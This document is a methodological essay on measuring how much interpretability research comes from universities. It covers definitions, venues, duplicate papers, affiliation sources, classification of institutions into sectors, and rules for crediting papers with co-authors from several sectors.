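Mechanistic and NLP researchers hardly read each other's work. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. The labels also became inconsistent. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, classed activation patching as mechanistic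 but not the paper he credited with the technique.

Many NLP researchers later adopted the label, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point to the students and grants it attracted. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network". Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, so their account may favour its view, although they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda.

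The cultural definitions are a poor basis for measuring the academic share. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to communities by the lead authors' networks and background, so the academic share of a set chosen this way would partly reflect the selection rule. The broad technical definition avoids this problem. It is also easier to apply to abstracts than the narrow one, because authors usually mention that they examined activations but may not mention how they tested for causes.

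### How Mosbach and colleagues drew the line in NLP

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studies how much interpretability research influences the rest of NLP, and it uses a deliberately broad definition. Its category, "interpretability and analysis", covers papers that aim for a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of NLP models, methods or systems, including work on how models change during training and on their limitations and robustness. A paper that tests a model's answers without examining its internals can qualify.

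In practice they relied mainly on conference tracks, the NLP counterpart of subject areas. The interpretability track at ACL and EMNLP grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other track that existed throughout that period. The field's main archive does not record tracks, so they collected the track labels from several sources. The names had changed so much since 2018 that they had to merge them into 27 standard ones.

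They also needed to label papers published elsewhere that cited the ACL and EMNLP papers, so they trained a classifier on titles and abstracts. Across all categories, its F1 score was 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. They point out that a paper often fits more than one track. On the narrower task of separating interpretability and analysis papers from all others, the classifier was right 78.1% of the time on one set of papers and 87.8% on another.

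A classifier that judges 88% of papers correctly can still select mostly unrelated papers when the topic is rare. Suppose 400 of 10,000 papers are about interpretability and the classifier is equally accurate on both groups. It will find 352 of the 400 but also include 1,152 of the other 9,600, so about three quarters of its selection will be wrong. Current language models probably do better than a classifier from 2024, but a keyword search beforehand is still worthwhile because it removes most of the unrelated papers before the model can misjudge them.

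### How the boundary could change the academic share

A broad definition of interpretability includes explainable AI (XAI) papers, while a narrow one may include only work motivated by safety. The broad set plausibly has a higher academic share, because mechanistic interpretability has roots in companies. This is a hypothesis, since nobody appears to have published a count comparing the two sets by affiliation.

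The hypothesis is open to doubt because companies also work on XAI. The title page of the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Bosch and eBay alongside three universities. They surveyed 43 people with experience of explainability or interpretable models, of whom 67% were in academia and 21% in industry. That fits the hypothesis, but the sample is small and consists of survey respondents rather than authors of papers.

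Requiring a safety motive is also different from requiring a mechanistic method. A university group and a company might run the same experiment on a model's activations, but mention safety only in the company's abstract. A rubric that requires a safety motive would then exclude the university paper and lower the academic share.

The size of the effect depends on the mix of papers. If *m* is the mechanistic proportion of a wide set, then:

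academic share of the wide set = *m* × share among mechanistic papers + (1 − *m*) × share among the rest

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 19% of the papers were primarily about mechanistic interpretability. Suppose, for illustration, that universities had 60% of the credit for those papers and 80% for the rest. A study of all the papers would then correctly report an academic share of 76%, while a study of only the mechanistic papers would correctly report 60%.

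The mix also varies between conferences, which can create a false trend. Mechanistic papers made up 8% of the set at ICML 2023 and 30% at ICLR 2025. With the same invented shares, the overall academic share would drop from about 78% to 74% even though the academic share of each kind of research stayed the same. Labelling each paper in the wide set as mechanistic or not would reveal this effect and also test the hypothesis.

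## Choosing between main conferences, workshops and preprints

Counts of mechanistic interpretability research differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they cover different sources. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on the subject in 2025, across three venues. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop alone received more than three times as many submissions that year. *Mechanist* (2026) collected about 13,000 papers and research blogs, using the open publication database OpenAlex and blogs that academic databases do not index. Looser definitions and a longer period account for some of the gap, but a count limited to a few conferences leaves out most writing on the subject.

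The missing work may also come from different institutions, because each kind of venue selects for something different.

### Main conferences

Main conferences select for finished work that passes full review. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, of which 5,042 were withdrawn by their authors and 13,763 reached a decision. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions (the official acceptance rate) and 39% of those that reached a decision. ICML 2026 received 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026), and accepted roughly 6,600, or 28%.

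This process plausibly favours large companies and well-funded universities, which can pay for the extra experiments that reviewers ask for. The best evidence comes from NLP, where industry authors are more common at the leading conferences than at the workshops. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the gap between EMNLP and the workshops opened from 2016, mainly because industry papers at EMNLP increased sharply.

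The choice of main conference also affects the measured share. At EACL, the European NLP conference, 24% of papers had an industry author, which is closer to the workshops' 18% than to EMNLP's 35%.

Adding workshops can raise the academic share noticeably. Between 2000 and 2024, industry authors appeared on an average of 18% of workshop papers and 32% of other papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 4,510 papers at ACL 2025, of which 1,165 were in workshops. At those average rates, 68% of the papers outside the workshops would have no industry author, and including the workshops would raise that to 72%.

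Nobody appears to have made this comparison for interpretability, and the result could be the opposite. Company researchers helped build the field's workshops, and some company work appears only on company websites, so neither kind of count includes it.

### Workshops

Workshops select for early, short or specialised work. NeurIPS, which hosted 63 of them in 2025, calls them "a less formal setting for the exchange of ideas". The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop accepted papers of four or nine pages that year. BlackboxNLP's 2026 *Call for Papers* includes a special track for reproducing earlier interpretability results, because the organisers consider such work hard to publish.

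A four-page workshop paper on unfinished work suits students, newcomers, and fellows whose training programmes may give them only ten weeks for a project. Workshops therefore probably over-represent universities and training programmes, but the evidence for this in interpretability is limited.

Established academic groups publish at both main conferences and workshops. MCML (2025), a machine-learning centre in Munich, announced 51 papers at NeurIPS 2025, with 38 in the main track and 13 in workshops. These papers cover all of machine learning, not just interpretability, and there is no comparable figure for a company.

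A single programme can also add a lot of papers to a venue. Algoverse, a company that mentors school and university students, charges $3,325 for a 12-week online course and expects participants to submit to AI conferences, according to Futurism. GHLL's *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* (2025) reports that Algoverse's head claimed 113 papers in 2025, many co-authored with students, and that 89 were due to appear at one leading conference. The coverage does not include a count of interpretability papers, but a programme of that size could easily change the mix of institutions at a workshop with a few hundred submissions.

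### Preprints

arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, accepts nearly anything that looks like a relevant scientific paper. It probably gives independent researchers and small groups a larger share than conferences do, since nobody has to pass peer review.

arXiv has an entry requirement for first-time authors, which changed in January 2026. Previously, those with an e-mail address from a university or other research institution could usually post without further checks. Now all first-time authors need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). The old rule favoured people at universities. The new one may still favour them, because a doctoral student usually has a supervisor who can endorse the paper, while an independent newcomer may know nobody who qualifies.

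arXiv has also introduced one-year bans for authors who post unchecked AI-generated text. After a ban, they must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before posting it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. If the academic share of preprints rises between 2025 and 2026, these rules could be part of the reason.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 and found published versions of about 77%. The published preprints more often had multiple authors. Including the unpublished preprints would therefore give more weight to small teams and people working alone, whatever their affiliation.

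Main conferences are the best base for comparing interpretability with machine learning as a whole, because most of the available baselines come from conferences. A study of who does interpretability research should also include workshops and preprints, and report each separately to show how much the academic share varies by venue.

### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has changed

The workshop's programme chairs analysed all the submissions to its three editions:

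| | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Papers with a single author | about 9% | not stated | 24% |
| Papers whose first author led more than one submission | about 6% | not stated | 19% |

Without affiliations, the analysis cannot show whether universities' share rose or fell. Solo authorship is a poor substitute, because a professor, a student and a company engineer can all submit alone. The chairs could probably work out the answer, since authors submitted through OpenReview in 2025 and their profiles there list affiliations. Most workshops never reveal who wrote the rejected papers, so outsiders cannot do the same analysis.

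The figures do show several ways in which the academic share could move for reasons unrelated to how much research universities do.

The 2026 edition accounts for 63% of all submissions so far. An academic share pooled over the three editions would mostly describe 2026, so each edition needs its own percentage.

A paper with more authors has more chances to include someone from a university. If universities appeared on 85% of papers with several authors and 50% of solo papers, the rise in solo papers alone would lower universities' any-author share from 82% in 2024 to 77% in 2026. Fractional counting, which divides one point among a paper's authors, has a different problem because it gives a solo author five times the weight of someone on a five-author paper.

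**Rejection before review.** In 2026 the chairs ran two automated checks, one for abstracts that seemed heavily AI-generated and one for invented references. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper, and they rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review. If 70% of the submissions came from universities, the university share of the papers that went to reviewers could be anywhere from 68% to 76%, depending on who wrote the rejected ones.

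Papers that read as heavily AI-generated had a much lower acceptance rate, and solo papers read as more AI-generated than average. Solo papers are therefore probably a smaller share of acceptances than of submissions. If many solo authors are independent researchers, the academic share would be higher among acceptances.

The venue had room for roughly 200 posters in 2026, so the chairs accepted further papers as virtual posters if they met the chairs' standard. The full list of acceptances is therefore less selective than the list of in-person posters, and the two could give different academic shares. A count should include both groups and record which one each paper belongs to. Otherwise, readers comparing 2026 with earlier editions could mistake an effect of the new category for a change in who does the research.

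### Other interpretability workshops

BlackboxNLP (2025) accepted 28 full papers, 26 short abstracts and 3 reports on a shared task, from 99 submissions. All seven organisers and both keynote speakers were at universities, but this is weak evidence about the authors' affiliations, which the contents pages do not list. Anyone could collect the affiliations from the published papers in an afternoon, but the proceedings omit the 26 abstracts, so a count based on them would miss nearly half of the accepted work.

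NEMI (2025), the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, is harder to use. It lists one presenter per poster and no affiliations, so someone would have to find a preprint of each paper to identify the other authors. It took place at Northeastern University in Boston and probably over-represents nearby universities.

### One study, several papers

A study can appear first as a preprint, then at a workshop and finally at a main conference, and the workshops encourage this. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS, its host conference, and in 2026 it also invited papers already accepted at the ICML main conference. The Actionable Interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 had a separate track, with no second review, for accepted ICML papers, so every paper in that track duplicated a conference paper.

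The same work can also appear at two workshops. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* appears in both the list of 2025 ICML workshop posters and the November 2025 BlackboxNLP programme.

BlackboxNLP's full papers should cause fewer problems because the workshop formally publishes them as archival papers, which cannot be published elsewhere. Authors may submit to some other venues at the same time, but in 2025 they had to withdraw the other submission if BlackboxNLP accepted the paper for its archival track. The workshop's short abstracts have no such restriction and may describe work that has already appeared.

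Duplicates distort the academic share only if some sectors produce them at a higher rate than others. For example, universities might produce 70 of 100 studies and companies the other 30. If 40 of the university studies but only 5 of the company studies appear at both a workshop and a conference, counting every appearance as a separate paper would credit universities with 110 of 145 papers, or 76% instead of 70%.

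### Merging the versions

Matching identical titles finds most duplicates. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 66% of the preprints had a published version with the same title and 11% had one with a different title, so exact matching would have missed about one published preprint in seven. One preprint on medical imaging had four different titles in four successive versions.

The share of preprints that appear to have been published also depends on the database. *PreprintResolver* (2023) describes an earlier attempt to match preprints to Web of Science, which found published versions of less than 20% of computer science preprints. Web of Science leaves out most of the field's conference papers, so a preprint without a match there may still have been published.

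A workable procedure is to start with the most certain matches:

1. **Match by arXiv number.** Join any records that share one. The Hugging Face dataset of ICML 2026 papers includes the number where it is known.
2. **Match by exact title.** Ignore capitals and punctuation, and require the first author of one version to appear somewhere in the other version's author list. This allows for changes in author order.
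3. **Look for changed titles.** Compare the remaining papers by the meaning of their titles and abstracts and by the overlap in authors' surnames. *PreprintMatch* (2022) measures that overlap as the number of shared names divided by the number of different names across both lists. If one version has four authors and the other has the same four plus a fifth, the overlap is 4/5, or 0.8.
4. **Check uncertain pairs by hand.** The same team often writes several papers on closely related questions. Merge two papers only if they report the same main result, even if the longer one adds experiments.
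5. **Keep every version on file.** Mark one as the version that counts, so that other people can apply a different rule.

Versions of the same paper may list different affiliations. Suppose a doctoral student posts a preprint, presents it at a workshop and joins a company before the conference collects final versions. The preprint lists the student's university, but the conference paper may list the company.

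The simplest rule is to use the conference version if there is one, then the archival workshop paper, then the latest preprint. This matches baselines such as Bosten and Kleinberg's, which take affiliations from published papers. However, it sometimes credits a new employer for work done at a university. Recording the affiliations on the earliest version too makes it possible to calculate the share both ways and see how much job changes affect it. Combining the affiliations from all versions is worse, because a paper by a student who moved to a company between versions would look like a collaboration between a university and a company.

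Each study also needs to be assigned to a single year. If a preprint from August 2025 became a conference paper in July 2026, counting it under 2026 is better for comparisons with conference baselines, while 2025 is better for tracking when the research became public.

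## Reading affiliations and sorting institutions into sectors

The paper's first page, the author's OpenReview profile and a database such as OpenAlex can list three different institutions for the same author, especially if the author has changed jobs. The next step is to assign each institution to a sector. Studies disagree most about how to classify nonprofits, government institutes and startups.

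### Three sources of affiliations

A paper's first page shows the affiliations its authors chose to declare when they finished it. Kotseruba and colleagues used PDFs because Google Scholar gives only a person's current affiliation, and the bibliographic databases dblp and Crossref have none for most authors. Automatic reading failed for about 1% of their PDFs, in some cases because the file was an image.

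Paper Copilot, a conference statistics website, also takes affiliations from the published papers, and it shares the raw data. Its *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists Tsinghua University 859 times and Google 550 times but does not sort institutions into sectors. The overview does not define its units. The country figures must count authors, because China is listed 12,046 times and only 5,275 papers were accepted, but the institution figures could count authors or papers.

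OpenReview profiles contain a dated career history, which can be used to look up where an author worked when a paper was submitted. According to OpenReview's guide *Entering Institutional Data*, every position needs a start date and the institution's name, country and web domain, and past positions also need an end date. The dates can be coarse, as in the sample profile in *Introduction to Profiles*, which gives only a year.

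The sample script in *How to create a custom submission export* can extract the wrong entry for older papers because it prints the first item in each author's history, which is the current position. Running it today on papers from 2023 gives the authors' employers in 2026.

OpenAlex links authors to standardised institutions, which saves most of the work, but some links are missing. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found that OpenAlex sometimes had no affiliation text for an entire paper. Checks against the published articles also found errors in Scopus, a commercial database, so a disagreement between the two databases does not show which is wrong.

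The gaps are uneven. *Beyond openness* (2025) found affiliation text for only 68% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex, and linked institutions for 44%. The gap may differ for conference papers, but a similar one would remove many university papers. OpenAlex also held no papers from Anthropic when Strauss and colleagues used it.

The database also sometimes adds institutions that an author does not belong to. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, shows a record that combines an author's real affiliation with organisations from the funding section and an apparently unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company. An error like this can make a university paper funded by a company grant look like one written jointly with the company.

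#### When an author changes jobs

Suppose a doctoral student submits a paper in May 2025, joins a frontier developer in September, and moves to a startup in 2026. In December 2026, someone counts the papers from that year's conferences and the year before:

| Source | Institution it gives |
|---|---|
| First page of the final paper | The university, the developer or both, as the author chose |
| OpenReview history, matched to the submission date | The university |
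| OpenReview current position | The startup |
| OpenAlex | Whatever the version it processed listed, or nothing |

Such moves probably lower the measured academic share more often than they raise it, because doctoral students have to leave their posts and many go to companies. Suppose universities employ 75% of authors at publication, and each year a tenth of those still at universities leave for companies while nobody moves the other way. After three years, counting authors by current position would put the academic share at only 55%. Older papers would look less academic than they were, which could hide a real decline in the academic share.

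A paper's first page is the best main source for affiliations because it does not change after publication and most of the baselines rely on it. OpenReview histories can fill in missing entries and reveal job changes. OpenAlex is more useful as a check.

### How Yamauchi and Katsurai sorted 20,549 papers

In *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Kazuhiro Yamauchi and Marie Katsurai describe one of the most detailed procedures for sorting institutions into sectors. They downloaded papers from 2010 to 2023 from two general AI conferences, 12,517 from AAAI and 8,032 from IJCAI.

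The PDFs first went through GROBID, a program that extracts titles, authors and affiliations from papers. The extracted affiliations are messy. One included a department, the University of Waterloo and its full street address, and the University of California, Berkeley appeared under several department names. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) also reports duplicate, incorrect and missing affiliations in GROBID's output, and leaves institutions out for that reason.

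A second program, S2AFF, finds the institution's name in each affiliation text and looks it up in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of research organisations. Yamauchi and Katsurai accepted a match only if its score was above 0.9. Of 25,581 different affiliation texts, 22,408 had an accepted match and 3,173 did not. The accepted matches covered 2,648 distinct names.

S2AFF returns only the single best name, which is a problem when one text contains two affiliations. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of NLP papers, gives the example of a text that contains both the University of California, Los Angeles and Amazon. S2AFF would probably drop one of them, and a joint paper could then be counted as purely academic or purely industrial.

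The registry supplies a type for each matched name. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted "company" as industry and the other seven types (education, healthcare, archive, nonprofit, government, facility and other) as academic.

For names without a match, they used three automatic classifiers:

1. **Lists and keywords.** The first classifier checked a list of institutions that an earlier study had labelled. If a name was not on it, the classifier looked for "Universi", "Academ", "School", "Polytech", "Department", "Univ." or "Dept." Names with any of these counted as academic, and all others as industry.
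2. **Web search.** The second removed things like postcodes and country names, then searched Google for the rest. It looked for ".edu", ".ac" or ".gov" in the addresses of the top three results, as a sign of an academic institution.
3. **Machine learning.** The third learned typical wording from 31,785 names with known registry types. Only 1,204 of them, or 4%, were companies, so it had few examples of what a company's name looks like.

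When all three classifiers agreed, Yamauchi and Katsurai accepted the answer. They disagreed on 1,842 institutions, which four people checked by reading the original PDFs and searching the web. The checking took about 35 hours, or just over a minute per institution if that is the four people's combined time.

The published numbers do not quite fit this description. The classifiers agreed on 3,970 institutions and disagreed on 1,842, a total of 5,812, but only 3,173 names lacked a match. Adding the 2,648 matched names gives 5,821, nine more than the number of votes. The classifiers may therefore have voted on nearly every name, including those that already had a registry type. If so, it is unclear which label was used when the vote and the registry differed.

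The procedure identified 1,919 papers written jointly with companies and 18,353 with no company author. Even if companies alone wrote the remaining 277, only about 11% of all the papers had a company author. Bosten and Kleinberg found 28% in NLP, though at different venues and over a longer period.

### What the two-way split would do to interpretability

The procedure could treat institutions that are neither universities nor companies in opposite ways, depending on whether the registry includes them:

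| Name on the paper | With a registry match | Without a match, by keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Northeastern University | Academic | Academic |
| OpenAI | Industry if typed as a company, academic if typed as a nonprofit | Industry |
| EleutherAI | Academic if typed as a nonprofit | Industry |
| MATS | Academic unless typed as a company | Industry |
| UK AI Security Institute | Academic | Industry |
| "Independent" | No suitable entry | Industry |

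The last column applies if the name is not on the earlier study's list. It shows only one of the three votes, so a person might still correct the result.

Either rule classifies most universities correctly. But "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" contains none of the seven keywords, so if the match failed, the keyword rule would classify the addition study by Kantamneni and Tegmark as industry. The keyword rule could also wrongly count a company's "Research Department" as academic, because that name contains a keyword.

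OpenAI is a frontier developer with a complicated legal form. According to its *Our structure*, it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. That subsidiary has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and the nonprofit still controls it. A registry could reasonably list OpenAI as a nonprofit, and its papers would then count as academic under the two-way split.

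EleutherAI began as a loose collection of volunteers and later founded a nonprofit that focuses on alignment and interpretability, as The NonProfit Times reported. It would be classified as academic if the registry listed it as a "nonprofit", and the keyword rule would classify it as industry otherwise. The web search would probably also indicate industry, unless a university or government page was among the top three results. The machine-learning classifier would then determine whether a person checked the classification.

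MATS is a training programme, and labelling it either academic or industry would be misleading. The academic label would credit universities with work done under company mentors, while the industry label would count doctoral students on a fellowship as company staff.

The first classifier would label the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as industry because "institute" is not one of the keywords. The web search would probably produce a vote for academia because the institute's website has a ".gov.uk" address. A person would then resolve the split vote, but could choose only between academia and industry.

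When a researcher has no institution and lists "Independent" as their affiliation, the keyword rule classifies it as a company. Interpretability has many independent researchers, so this mistake could noticeably lower the academic share.

New institutes are the most likely to lack a match. According to ROR's *General questions*, the registry takes requests for additions and changes, and publishes updates about once a month. A young research group may be missing because nobody has asked ROR to add it. If someone does, the group's classification could change from industry to academia between two editions of a count.

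The title page of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how much this could matter. Of the 29 authors, nine are at universities and 13 are at Apollo Research, nonprofits, small research groups or MATS. If the registry listed all 13 authors' institutions under non-company types, 22 authors, or 76%, would count as academic. If it listed none of those institutions and the keyword rule decided, the figure would be 31%.

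The same decision matters less in AI research generally. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* used OpenAlex's institution types, which come from the same registry, for 17,783 papers. Companies made up 19.79% of the institution entries, nonprofits 2.77% and government bodies 1.27%. Moving all the nonprofits and government bodies into or out of the academic group would change the academic share by about four percentage points.

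### Searching for a list of names

A much simpler method is to search each paper for the names of well-known institutions. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, did this for papers from NeurIPS, ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR from 2015 to 2019. They downloaded 10,807 papers and extracted searchable text from 10,772.

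They searched the top of each paper for 16 academic terms, such as "University", "EPFL" and "Planck", and 34 industry terms, such as "Google", "IBM" and "Tencent". To avoid cherry-picking, they took the terms only from existing lists of institutions that often appear at such conferences. They counted a paper with both kinds of terms as mixed.

At least one recognised term appeared in 90.2% of the searchable papers, leaving about 1,056 with none. Hagendorff and Meding report 6,632 purely academic papers, which is 62% of all searchable papers and 68% of those with a recognised term. If every paper without a recognised term were purely academic, the share of all searchable papers would be 71%. The two researchers advise reading the results as general trends, not exact numbers.

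The 90.2% also doesn't measure whether the recognised papers were put in the right group. A joint paper by a university and an unlisted company counts as purely academic because it contains only an academic term. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so using it for interpretability papers today would class a joint paper by MIT and Anthropic as purely academic and leave a paper by Anthropic alone unrecognised. Both errors raise the academic share if unrecognised papers are left out.

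Some of the labels are also debatable. Mila counts as academic, but the Vector Institute, a similar Canadian institute, counts as industry, as does Data61, part of Australia's national science agency.

Searching for parts of words can also misclassify papers. Hagendorff and Meding put spaces around "MIT", "NEC" and "Intel" so that a word like "admit" would not count as a university. They do not mention doing this for "MILA", whose letters also appear in "similar". For ICML papers from 2017 onwards, they searched up to the first 5,000 characters, which would normally include the abstract, so a company paper with "similar" in its abstract could have counted as mixed. They compared their search terms with a list of English words, so they may have caught this.

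Their method also does not connect institutions to individual authors, which fractional counting requires. It can show that a paper involves both a university and a company, but not that four of its five authors work at the university.

A list of institution names is quick to apply and easy for others to check. For interpretability, it would need far more names, including the frontier developers, Apollo Research, EleutherAI and Goodfire, and someone would have to update it every year.

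### A scheme with separate sectors

Existing studies differ widely in how they classify institutions that are neither universities nor large companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) matched names to a list of universities and to Crunchbase, a database of companies, and grouped nonprofit researchers with academics. *What Limits Us?* used a language model to separate large companies from everyone else.

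| Study | Nonprofits | Government institutes | Small startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* | With universities | With universities | Industry |
| *Towards Industrial Convergence* | With universities | Unclear | Industry |
| *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* | In neither group | In neither group | Industry |
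| *What Limits Us?* | With universities | With universities | With universities |

*What Limits Us?* defines a large company as one on the Forbes Global 2000, or a lab or subsidiary of one. This definition suits a comparison between very large companies and everyone else, but it would work poorly for interpretability. The Forbes list includes only publicly traded companies, so a privately held frontier developer would be grouped with universities.

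Registry types do not solve the problem either. OpenAlex's *Institution types* gives the Max Planck Society as an example of a nonprofit and France's CNRS as an example of a government agency, although both are largely publicly funded and run research institutes. Counting only the "education" type as academic would exclude both.

It is safer to record narrow sectors and combine them later. The following would cover most interpretability papers:

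| Sector | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University | Institutions that award degrees, and the hospitals and institutes they run | MIT, Stanford |
| Government body | State agencies and publicly funded research institutes | UK AI Security Institute, CNRS, Max Planck Society |
| Frontier developer | Companies that train the most capable models, whatever their legal form | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
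| Startup | Other companies younger than a stated age, such as ten years | Goodfire, Leap Laboratories |
| Other company | All remaining companies | IBM, Bosch |
| Nonprofit | Private nonprofit research groups | EleutherAI, FAR AI |
| Training programme | Fellowships under mentors from elsewhere | MATS |
| Independent | Authors who say that they have no institution | "Independent researcher" |
| Unknown | Missing, unreadable or ambiguous affiliations | A blank, or only "AI Lab" |

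With these labels, the strict academic share is the credit for the first row. Adding government bodies and nonprofits gives a figure closer to Bosten and Kleinberg's non-industry group. Anyone who disagrees with one decision can move that sector and recalculate, which is impossible if the only labels are "academic" and "industry".

Some institutions could fit more than one sector, so the choice should be written down. Mila and the Vector Institute, for example, should go in the same sector, whichever is chosen. Each institution should be labeled according to what it was in the year of the paper, because institutions change. EleutherAI was a volunteer group before it became a nonprofit, and a startup can become a frontier developer.

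"Independent" and "unknown" need to be separate categories, because authors state that they are independent, while an empty field may only mean that the software failed to read a university's name. OpenReview makes the distinction easier by giving everyone who selects "Independent Researcher" the same domain, independent-researcher.org.

*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) provides a precedent for reporting unknown affiliations. It sorted affiliations at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR by country, excluded those it could not resolve from the shares, and published their number for each conference and year. At ICML 2017, the unresolved affiliations were equivalent to 3.8 of 434 papers. Bosten and Kleinberg, by contrast, counted affiliations they were unsure about as non-industry.

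Leaving out papers with unknown affiliations is reasonable when there are few of them, but it is riskier in interpretability, where small groups are probably harder to identify than universities. If 60 of 100 papers come from universities, 30 come from other sectors and 10 have unknown affiliations, leaving out the unknowns gives an academic share of 67%. The true share could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, and the lower end is more likely if most of the unknowns are from small groups.

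A language model can suggest sector labels, but people should check them. For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal tested three models on 100 hand-checked records. Each model correctly labeled between 86% and 91% of them as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. A scheme with nine sectors would probably produce more errors.

Checking every institution by hand is realistic for a field of this size. If a set of interpretability papers contained 500 different institutions, and each took as long to check as the disputed ones in Yamauchi and Katsurai's study, the work would take nine to ten hours. The list could be reused in later years, with checks only for new names and institutions that have changed type.

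## Choosing how to credit papers with authors from several sectors

Once every author has been assigned a sector, papers written entirely at universities are easy to count. Papers with authors from several sectors, such as one by a doctoral student and an engineer at Anthropic, need a counting rule, and the choice of rule can change the academic share by tens of percentage points.

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has many rules for crediting papers. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 that researchers had introduced since 1981, although only three appeared in four or more research evaluations. In a sample of 99 bibliometric studies that Gauffriau cites, the choice of rule could affect the results of about two thirds.

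### The rules and the questions they answer

In the formulas below, *N* is the number of papers in the set. For each paper, *n* is the number of authors, *u* is the number who work at universities, and *c* is the number of citations.

| Rule | Academic share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any-author | Papers with *u* ≥ 1, ÷ *N* | How many papers did universities take part in? |
| Single-sector-only | Papers with *u* = *n*, ÷ *N* | How many did universities write without other sectors? |
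| First-author | Papers with a university first author, ÷ *N* | Where did the main hands-on researcher work? |
| Last-author | Papers with a university last author, ÷ *N* | Where did the likely supervisor work? |
| Lead | Papers that someone judges a university to have led, ÷ *N* | Who ran the project? |
| Fractional | Sum of *u*/*n* over all papers, ÷ *N* | How much of the authorship came from universities? |
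| Citation-weighted | Sum of *c* × *u*/*n*, ÷ sum of *c* | How much of the credit for cited work goes to universities? |

In the bibliometric literature, any-author counting is called "whole" or "full" counting, first-author counting is called "straight" counting, and fractional counting by author is called "complete-fractionalized" counting. Citations can be combined with any of these rules, and the table shows them with fractional counting.

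Crediting each sector only with papers written entirely within it leaves a group of mixed papers, and studies differ in what they include in that group. *Who should I Collaborate with?* (Abuwala, Zhang and Wang, 2023) sorts about 13,000 NLP papers into academia, industry and hybrid. For convenience, it puts think tanks, national laboratories and government agencies in the hybrid group. A paper written entirely at the UK AI Security Institute would therefore be grouped with joint papers by universities and companies. It is clearer to call a paper mixed only if its authors come from more than one sector.

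### Four invented papers

Suppose a set contains these four papers:

- **Paper 1** has four university authors.
- **Paper 2** has four university authors, including the first, and a company author last.
- **Paper 3** has four company authors, including the first and last, and two university authors.
- **Paper 4** has a training-programme fellow first, then a university author, and a company author last.

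Under fractional counting, universities get 1 point for Paper 1, 4/5 for Paper 2, 2/6 for Paper 3 and 1/3 for Paper 4. That is 2.47 of 4 points, or 62%. The other rules give very different results:

| Rule | Universities | Companies | Training programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-author | 100% | 75% | 25% | 200% |
| Single-sector-only | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| First-author | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
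| Last-author | 25% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Fractional | 62% | 30% | 8% | 100% |

All of these numbers are correct, but someone could quote the first row to show that universities dominate, or the second or fourth to show the opposite.

Lead attribution depends on which author counts as the lead. Universities get credit for Papers 1 and 2, or 50%, if it is the first author, but only for Paper 1, or 25%, if it is the last author, on the view that last authors usually direct the work. The choice matters most for institutions whose staff often mentor others, as Google DeepMind's two figures in the tracker showed.

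If every paper has equal weight, the university-only share is the lowest that any of these rules can give and the any-author share is the highest. Under every rule, papers with only university authors count fully as academic and papers with no university authors don't count at all, so the results can differ only on papers that have both university and other authors. The gap between the two shares is the proportion of these mixed papers.

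The choice of crediting rule affects the academic share much more in some datasets than in others. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, found so few joint papers among AI publications since 2012 that the academic share is between 93% and 98% whichever rule is used. Their data cover only universities and companies.

The gap is much wider in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal's study of AI preprints. For 2025 they classified 18,335 papers as academic only, 2,594 as industry only and 7,441 as mixed. The academic share is 65% if only the academic-only papers count and 91% if mixed papers count too. Another 16,462 papers had unclear affiliations. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these by hand and judged 62% to be academic only and 30% mixed. Dividing the unclear papers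 in those proportions gives almost the same shares, 64% and 91%.

If companies co-author more of the papers in interpretability than in AI generally, the choice of rule will matter more there too.

### Full or fractional counting?

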